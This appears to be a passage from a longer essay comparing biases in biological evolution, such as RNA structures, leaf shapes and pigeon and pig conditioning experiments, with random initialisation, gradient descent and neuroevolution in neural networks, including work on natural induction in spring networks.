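Johnston and colleagues' third example is less convincing. They used a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 adjustable quantities and found that the natural rhythm of one key molecule was the simplest and most common result of random settings. But they set each quantity by multiplying its natural value by a number between 0.25 and 2, so the sample was centred on the real organism.

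### Leaves and development

In animals and plants, genes shape the body through a long process of development. Developmental bias is the tendency of this process to produce some forms more easily than others. It is harder to measure than bias in RNA, because nobody can list all the possible bodies and count the genotypes for each. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a bias towards simplicity in biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented as a toy model of development, but notes that clear evidence from real organisms will be harder to find.

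The most detailed attempt so far is *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes* (2025). The researchers sorted about 9,000 pictures of leaves into four types, from unlobed to compound, and placed them on family trees of flowering plants. They inferred that lobed leaves had evolved into unlobed ones at a higher rate than the reverse. They then randomly changed a computer model of a growing leaf and treated every viable leaf as equally fit. The simulated leaves also became unlobed more readily than they became lobed.

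One reviewer asked why complex leaves exist at all if development favours simple ones. The researchers replied that the bias makes changes towards complexity rarer but doesn't prevent them. For example, suppose that in a given period 4% of lobed lineages become unlobed and 1% of unlobed lineages become lobed. These changes balance when 80% of lineages are unlobed, so 20% would have lobed leaves even without selection favouring them.

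Another reviewer pointed out that the leaf model has nearly 100 adjustable quantities, and that random changes in so many dimensions will drift towards the largest region, whatever the model describes. This is true, but it explains the bias rather than refuting it. Why unlobed leaves occupy the largest region depends on how leaves grow, so the worry is more serious if the model misrepresents that growth. Each simulated mutation changes only one quantity, whereas a real mutation may change several. The automatic sorting of the pictures also agreed with human judgement less than 80% of the time.

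The researchers say their results show that developmental bias is enough to produce the trend, and that selection may also have contributed. This is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

### The selectionist replies

A biologist who gives selection the main role can answer that past selection shaped the map from genes to traits. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) describes an organism's form as the result of inherited instructions that mutation and selection have shaped over a long history. If past selection favoured plants whose development reliably produced simple leaves, the bias towards simple leaves comes before selection on any new leaf shape but is partly a product of earlier selection. The same may be true of neural networks if ReLU became popular because it worked well, as Teney and colleagues suggest.

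This reply is stronger for leaves than for RNA. Genes control how a leaf develops, so selection can change that process. But chemistry determines which RNA bases pair and how strongly, and selection can't change chemistry.

Selection can also overcome the bias given enough time and a large enough population. In the earlier example, a trait with φ = 10^−8 took about 3.5 million generations to appear among 100,000 individuals. Among a billion individuals, it would take about 350. The common trait would still appear first, so the outcome also depends on whether the population can evolve from the common trait to the better one.

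The map itself may make such moves easier. Srivastava and colleagues describe work by Greenbury and colleagues, who assigned fitness at random to the traits in three realistic maps and looked for routes to the fittest trait along which fitness never fell. Features common to most maps made such routes more likely to exist. A population can drift among the many sequences for one trait until it is one mutation away from a better trait. But a population may not take such a route. In Schaper and Louis's contest, the population usually settled on the common structure first.

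Commenting on the symmetry paper, Ocklenburg and Mundorf pointed out that asymmetry between the two halves of the brain can be useful. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues agreed that selection can favour asymmetric forms. They expect earlier forms to be simpler than later ones, because populations need time to find rarer variants that may be fitter. Such a trend could help distinguish the two explanations, although it would also be expected if selection had gradually favoured more complex forms. Random mutations should also tend to simplify existing structures, which experimenters can test without reconstructing the past.

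Johnston and colleagues accept that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on the small effects of many genes. A population usually already contains plenty of variation in such traits, in every direction, so selection can act without a new mutation. Their argument applies mainly to the origin of new forms over long periods.

### The parallel with random weights

The genotype-phenotype map has the same mathematical form as the parameter-function map of a neural network.

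| Evolution | Neural network |
|---|---|
| A genetic sequence | A complete setting of the weights |
| The trait it produces | The function the network computes |
| *F*_*p*, the share of sequences that produce trait *p* | *P*(*f*), the probability that random weights produce function *f* |
| A mutation that leaves the trait unchanged | A change of weights that leaves the function unchanged |

Writing *F*_*p* as a sum over all sequences *g* makes the match clear:

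*F*_*p* = Σ_*g* 1[*g* produces *p*] × (1/*N*_*G*)

This is the formula for *P*(*f*) with sequences in place of weights and a sum in place of an integral. On a computer, the integral also becomes a sum, because each weight can take only a finite number of values. The remaining difference is that *F*_*p* counts every sequence equally, while the distribution of starting weights usually makes some weight settings more probable than others. The same upper bound on the probability of complex results applies to both maps, for the same reasons.

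The parallel is exact only for random sampling. Initialising a network draws all of its weights afresh, like writing out a whole genome at random. Organisms instead inherit a sequence and change a few letters of it, so what can appear next depends on the trait they already have through φ_*pq*, which has no equivalent in random initialisation.

Johnston and colleagues extend the comparison to training. They cite Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches functions about as often as random sampling does, and take it as support for applying the arrival of the frequent more widely. Here the comparison is only an analogy, because the formula for *T*_*p* describes random mutations in a population, whereas gradient descent changes a single network in a direction that the loss determines. The formula therefore can't explain why training agrees with random sampling, or why the agreement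 was much weaker when some of the training labels were wrong. Ard Louis is an author of both the biological and the neural-network studies behind the comparison, so tests by other groups would make it more secure.

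## How a learner's variation differs from mutation

Gradient descent changes a model to reduce its loss, whereas mutations occur regardless of need. Even so, the parallel with evolution may not end when training begins, since some psychologists have argued that learning is itself a kind of evolution. In 1960, Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge work by blind variation and selective retention. A person or animal tries things without knowing which will succeed, and keeps those that do. B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape animal behaviour, similarly argued in his 1981 article "Selection by Consequences" that reward makes an action more common in an animal's behaviour much as natural selection makes a trait more common in a species.

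Reward explains at most which actions an animal keeps, not which ones it tries, and experiments with pigeons suggest that this distinction matters a great deal.

### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) claims that a reward strengthens whatever action it happens to follow, even if the action did not cause it. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of his eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner thought that each bird had happened to be performing its action when food arrived, and that the food made the bird repeat the action, so it was more likely to be doing the same thing when food next came. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 40* (2024), he compares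 this to human superstition, because the bird acts as if its behaviour produced the food.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated and extended the study. They also gave pigeons food at fixed times, typically every 12 seconds, but recorded what each bird did at each point between feedings. The birds developed interim activities soon after food, when no more was due for a while, and a terminal response that began later in the interval and continued until the food arrived. The terminal response was pecking for all six birds. According to a letter in the APS Observer's *Letter/Observer Forum*, the interim activities differed from bird to bird.

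The way pecking developed is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. If food strengthens whatever comes just before it, the most frequent action just before food should become more frequent. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes a bird in which pecking at the wall around the food hopper abruptly replaced that action. Pecking then remained the bird's main response just before food for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made a similar switch. Pecking had been infrequent in earlier sessions, so food had few chances to strengthen it by accident.

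Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that a theory of learning needs principles of variation, which explain the behaviours an animal produces in a situation before reward has acted on them, and principles of selection, which explain which of those behaviours reward then eliminates. The variation in their pigeons was not blind, in Campbell's sense, because the birds pecked when food was due and pecking is how pigeons eat.

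Later experiments did not always produce pecking. In *The basis of superstitious behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) compared three explanations: accidental reward, stimulus substitution (in which the bird treats something associated with food as if it were food), and food-seeking behaviour typical of the species. Their pigeons mostly approached the hopper wall, stepped from side to side, scratched, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, but did not peck it. Timberlake and Lucas note that Fenner had also seen very little pecking in 1980. This counts against stimulus substitution, since a pigeon that treated the wall as food should peck it. Accidental reward doesn't explain well why the birds still behaved so similarly, since accidents should reward different movements in different birds.

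Skinner's birds behaved differently from one another, perhaps because they were performing interim activities, which vary more. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) report Staddon and Simmelhag's argument that such activities don't count as superstitious, because they occur too long before the next food for it to strengthen them. A defender of Skinner could reply that reward had already strengthened pecking before the experiment, because every pigeon has eaten by pecking all its life. That may partly explain why pecking was available, but it would make pecking a product of the bird's earlier meals rather than of accidents in the experiment.

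### Animals that stopped doing what earned food

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially using Skinner's methods, reported a more dramatic problem in 1961. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" in return for food. The pigs did this eagerly at first, but over several weeks they began to drop the coins and push them along the ground with their snouts, as pigs do when they dig for food. Raccoons that had learned to put coins in a container started rubbing them together instead. These habits delayed the food, yet they became stronger. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, and Steele compares it to how pecking suddenly appeared in Staddon and Simmelhag's birds.

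If an animal's variation were unbiased and only reward acted on it, a habit that delayed food should have died out. Something else must have strengthened the pigs' rooting. The usual explanation is that the coins had become associated with food, and pigs root at things they associate with food. Brown and Jenkins had a similar result with pigeons, nearly all of which came to peck a key that lit up just before food arrived.

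These experiments complicate the test of removing the reward to see whether a behaviour remains. The food seems to have triggered behaviours that the animals were already disposed to produce. Without it, the pigeons would have had no reason to peck at the wall and the pigs no reason to root at coins. Neither habit would have appeared, and an experimenter might conclude that reward had selected them. To distinguish triggering from selection, an experimenter has to keep the reward and change whether it depends on the behaviour, as Skinner did with timed feeding.

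### Five differences from mutation

Learning does not require variation and selection. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Natural Induction* that gradient methods train neural networks without selecting among variant weights, units or networks. The table compares gradient learning with mutation under natural selection.

| | Mutation and natural selection | Gradient learning |
|---|---|---|
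| Does error direct the change? | No, mutations occur regardless of need | Yes, each step follows the slope of the loss |
| One learner or a population? | A population with many variants at once | Usually one network with one set of weights |
| What carries over? | Genes, but usually not what the parent learned | All the weights, with everything learned so far |
| What gets the credit? | The whole organism, through its number of offspring | Each weight separately, through its own derivative |
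| How far does a change spread? | To every trait the gene affects | To every input that depends on the same weights |

In a large network, a small random change to the weights is almost at right angles to the gradient of the loss. If the change lowers the loss, the average reduction is only √(2/(π*N*)) times that of a gradient step of the same length, where *N* is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is about 0.08%.

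A gradient is directed only towards a lower loss on the current examples. Training therefore directs a base model's habits towards better prediction, but not towards later reward, unless developers choose the text with later training in mind. Reward can then select among these habits as natural selection does among mutations, even though habits and mutations arise very differently.

Erden and Faltings (2025) explain in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that the gradient used to train a single network averages over the training examples, so examples that pull in opposite directions can leave a weight at a midpoint. If one example is fit best by a weight of 0 and another by a weight of 1, squared error is lowest at 0.5, which suits neither. A population could contain individuals with each value, and both types could survive if they lived in different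 conditions. A population can also recover from a bad start, because individuals without the fault can replace the others. When Nikishin and colleagues' agents could no longer learn from their experience, the researchers had to give them new random weights.

Organisms do not usually pass on what they learn. A network comes closer to doing so, since each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. Some bacteria, however, use CRISPR to store pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them, and their descendants inherit the resulting immunity. *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity* uses this to argue for a continuum between undirected mutation and the inheritance of acquired traits. A reviewer agreed that one can draw a continuum but thought it a stretch to claim that there is no fundamental distinction between the two, and the authors removed that claim.

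Natural selection assigns credit crudely. If an animal has one helpful mutation and one slightly harmful one, its offspring may inherit both, and selection can separate them only if they later occur in different individuals. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, computes how much each weight contributed to the error. Reinforcement learning is somewhere between the two. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a useless remark in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Backpropagation then computes how each weight affected those tokens, but it doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

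The two processes are most alike in how far changes spread. Correcting one of a network's answers changes others through shared weights. For example, learning about canaries raised a network's score for salmon being able to fly. A mutation can also change several traits if they all depend on the same gene. Buckley and colleagues add that if each gene controlled one trait independently, selection could not build up a general model of what had worked. But if genes interact in a network, selection on that network can lead to new traits that resemble earlier successful ones.

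### How selection on mutations can follow a gradient

Some parts of learning are as undirected as mutation. Random starting weights don't depend on the task. When an agent samples an action from its policy, the draw doesn't depend on whether that action will succeed this time, and reward changes the policy only afterwards. The policy's probabilities do reflect past rewards, much as a mutation's effects depend on the sequence the organism inherited.

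The difference in direction can also disappear when one looks at many mutations together. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied the following way of training a single network:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
2. Keep the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, keep the change with probability *e*^(−βΔ*L*), and otherwise undo it.
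3. Repeat.

The constant β sets how strict the selection is. To see why this resembles gradient descent, take a network with one weight, and suppose that the loss rises with slope *g* as the weight increases. A mutation ε that lowers the weight also lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps it. A mutation that raises the weight increases the loss by about *g*ε, so the procedure keeps it with a probability of about 1 − β*g*ε. Without any rejections, the average movement would be zero. The rejections subtract β*g*ε² for each upward mutation. Since half the mutations are upward and the average of ε² is σ², the average movement per attempt is

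−½βσ²*g*

Individual mutations are undirected, but the ones that survive move the weight, on average, as gradient descent would with a learning rate of ½βσ². For example, with σ = 0.01, β = 10 and a gradient of *g* = 2, the weight moves down by an average of 0.001 per attempt, a tenth of the size of a typical mutation.

If the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss, β is infinite and the average movement becomes

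−(σ/√(2π)) ∇*L*/|∇*L*|

The direction is still that of the gradient, but the size of the movement no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers, which learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent did. In a test with a finite β on a smaller network, single runs looked very little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it. The equivalence therefore describes the general tendency of training better than it describes any one network.

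It is also a poor guide to how many mutations learning takes. A mutation typically has a length of σ√*N*, so the formula for infinite β means the network moves downhill by only 1/√(2π*N*) of that length per attempted mutation. The network with 7,489 adjustable numbers needs about 217 attempts to move as far downhill as one gradient step of the same length would take it.

The proof holds only if the mutations are small enough that the loss is almost linear across them. With a finite β, the product βΔ*L* must also be small. The loss has to be a fixed function of the weights. The architecture can be of any kind but can't change during training, and the proof does not cover populations whose members exchange information. When Whitelam and colleagues made the mutations larger, the two methods diverged.

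These conditions rule out much of biological evolution. Changing one letter of an RNA sequence may leave its structure unchanged or replace it with another, so selection has no smooth slope to follow. The result shows that undirected variation can produce directed learning, but it doesn't show that genetic mutation usually does so the way gradient descent does.

Some of the similarity may still extend beyond the proof. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained networks to link animals and plants with their properties, a task like the one with the canary and the salmon. They trained some networks with gradient descent and others with a genetic algorithm, which tested 100 networks per generation and made the next generation by adding noise to the weights of the best three. Both groups of networks learned to separate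 animals from plants before they learned finer distinctions, so learning broad categories first doesn't require computing a gradient.

### Improvement without selection

Natural induction, the subject of Buckley and colleagues' paper, is an attempt to show that a system can adapt with neither a gradient computed by engineers nor selection among variants. Their model is a set of masses on a flat surface, joined by springs. Each spring has a natural length, but the springs pull against one another and can't all reach it. The masses settle into an arrangement that is a local minimum of the energy

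*V* = ½ Σ *k*(*r* − *l*)²

where *r* is the distance between two connected masses, *l* is the natural length of their spring and *k* is its stiffness. This arrangement is a local solution to the problem of satisfying the springs, and a different starting position may lead to a better or worse one.

Real springs also give way slightly when something holds them stretched or compressed. In the model, the natural length slowly changes towards the current length:

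d*l*/d*t* = (*k*/γ)(*r* − *l*)

A large γ makes the change slow. Once the springs have yielded to an arrangement, the network returns to it more easily. In a demonstration with 15 masses, more than 98% of random starting positions led back to the arrangement in which the springs had yielded.

If the masses had stayed in one arrangement for a long time, the network would have stored a memory of only that arrangement, so the researchers repeatedly jolted the masses into random positions. The network had time to settle after each jolt, but the springs changed so slowly that they adapted to many arrangements.

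The main experiment used 300 masses, with springs joining about half of the possible pairs. To check that the network was finding better solutions to the original problem and not just making the problem easier, the researchers restored the original springs in each learned arrangement and let the masses settle again. In 8 of 10 runs, the best learned energy was more than three standard deviations below the average for the original network. The median was 3.4 standard deviations below.

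If the logarithms of the energies follow a bell curve, as Buckley and colleagues say they approximately do, about one random start in 3,000 would do as well as the median run. Restarting the original network thousands of times could therefore find a solution that good, but with yielding springs the network comes to reach such solutions reliably. The comparison is slightly generous because it uses the best learned energy but the average unlearned one, though by the end the network was settling into very few arrangements.

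Buckley and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. First, in networks of this kind, arrangements with lower energy tend to attract the masses from a wider range of starting positions, so the network visits good arrangements more often and the springs adapt to those most. Second, the springs adapt to correlations between the positions of different masses, which can lead the network to new arrangements that combine features of several earlier ones, including arrangements better than any it has visited.

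This process differs from selection because the springs yield to bad arrangements in the same way as to good ones, even though the jolts produce undirected variants and the springs retain some of them. Good arrangements gain more influence because they are more common, not because anything measures their quality. Clipping works similarly in Shao and colleagues' account of random rewards, where it strengthens common habits whether or not they work. In both cases, strengthening what is common helps only if it is already fairly good.

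That is also the main limit on natural induction. The springs represent relationships between pairs of masses, and the problems consisted of constraints between pairs, so the learner's inductive bias suited the task. Buckley and colleagues admit that one can construct problems natural induction cannot solve. The jolts must be rare enough for the network to settle and frequent enough for it to sample many solutions. All the evidence comes from simulations that compared the network with itself before learning, so it doesn't show how natural induction would compare with simulated evolution on the same problem.

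The method also worked when a separate set of springs, which never yielded, defined the problem. In 8 of 10 runs, it again found solutions more than three standard deviations better than average. In a version of this with yes-or-no choices, it found solutions more than four standard deviations better than average in 8 of 10 runs.

In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) argue that networks of genes, metabolic reactions and species may meet the conditions for natural induction, and that natural selection could sometimes preserve adaptations that first arose through it. This has not been observed. In *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis*, Futuyma (2017) calls natural selection the only known cause of increased fitness. A spring network that satisfies its constraints does not contradict this, because Buckley and colleagues define adaptation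 as improved problem-solving rather than reproductive success. Challenging Futuyma's claim would require finding an organism that became fitter through natural induction without selection.

### Whether selection always comes first

A more general objection is that every bias that seems to come before selection may result from selection at an earlier stage. Evolution selected the brains of pigeons and pigs, and engineers selected ReLU, transformers and the usual ways of drawing starting weights. The objection certainly applies to some cases, such as Gaier and Ha's networks, because reward had shaped their architectures.

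The philosopher Daniel Grimmer argues that the success of randomly initialised networks doesn't support the view that minds start as blank slates, because engineers imposed the blank slate rather than testing it fairly against the alternative. He proposes to simulate the evolutionary pressures that shaped the human mind and let networks start from the result.

In Midler and Vazquez's method, evolutionary conditioning, each network trains briefly by gradient descent before the algorithm scores it. The best networks then pass on the weights they had before training, with some added noise. Selection therefore favours starting weights from which a network learns well, and nothing a network learns passes directly to its descendants.

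On the task with animals and plants, an ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the data to learn the links, while a network conditioned for 4,000 generations needed 148. The conditioned network also learned to distinguish all the levels of category at once, whereas the ordinary network learned broad categories first. In a second task, balancing a pole, conditioned networks did no better than untrained ones without further training, lasting about five time steps out of a possible 1,000. But their choices of left or right matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict.

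The conditioned network did not save any training overall. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes per network, the process used about 40 million passes to shorten the final training by about 1,450 passes.

The journal eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* with its reviewers' assessment, which calls the work useful but the evidence incomplete. In the public reviews, one reviewer asks for a comparison in which a network repeatedly trains a little and receives some noise, without selection, to show how much selection contributes. The same reviewer would have preferred evolution on a range of tasks, since networks that evolve on one task and then learn the same task may have acquired something specific to it. The other reviewer considers the method a rediscovery of earlier work on evolving starting weights for fast learning.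 That reviewer also suggests that the learning order may change simply because the conditioned weights push all the items apart, which would leave no shared pattern for the network to learn first.

The objection would fail even if selection did produce the faster learning. Selection acted on the starting weights across generations, before the final network's own training began, so it did not act on that network's habits during training. The starting weights therefore came after one kind of selection and before another. Similarly, natural selection may explain why pigeons peck for food, but the timed feedings in Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment do not. Whether a behaviour comes before selection depends on which selection one means. A base model's habit, for example, can come after training on prediction but before training on reward.

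Earlier selection also doesn't explain every trait it passes on. If researchers kept ReLU because it gave accurate trained networks, they did not keep it for making untrained networks put nearly every photograph in one class. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* that bias but not selection *for* it. Selection at any level requires variants that already exist, and the first ReLU network had its guessing bias before anyone could compare its accuracy with another network's.
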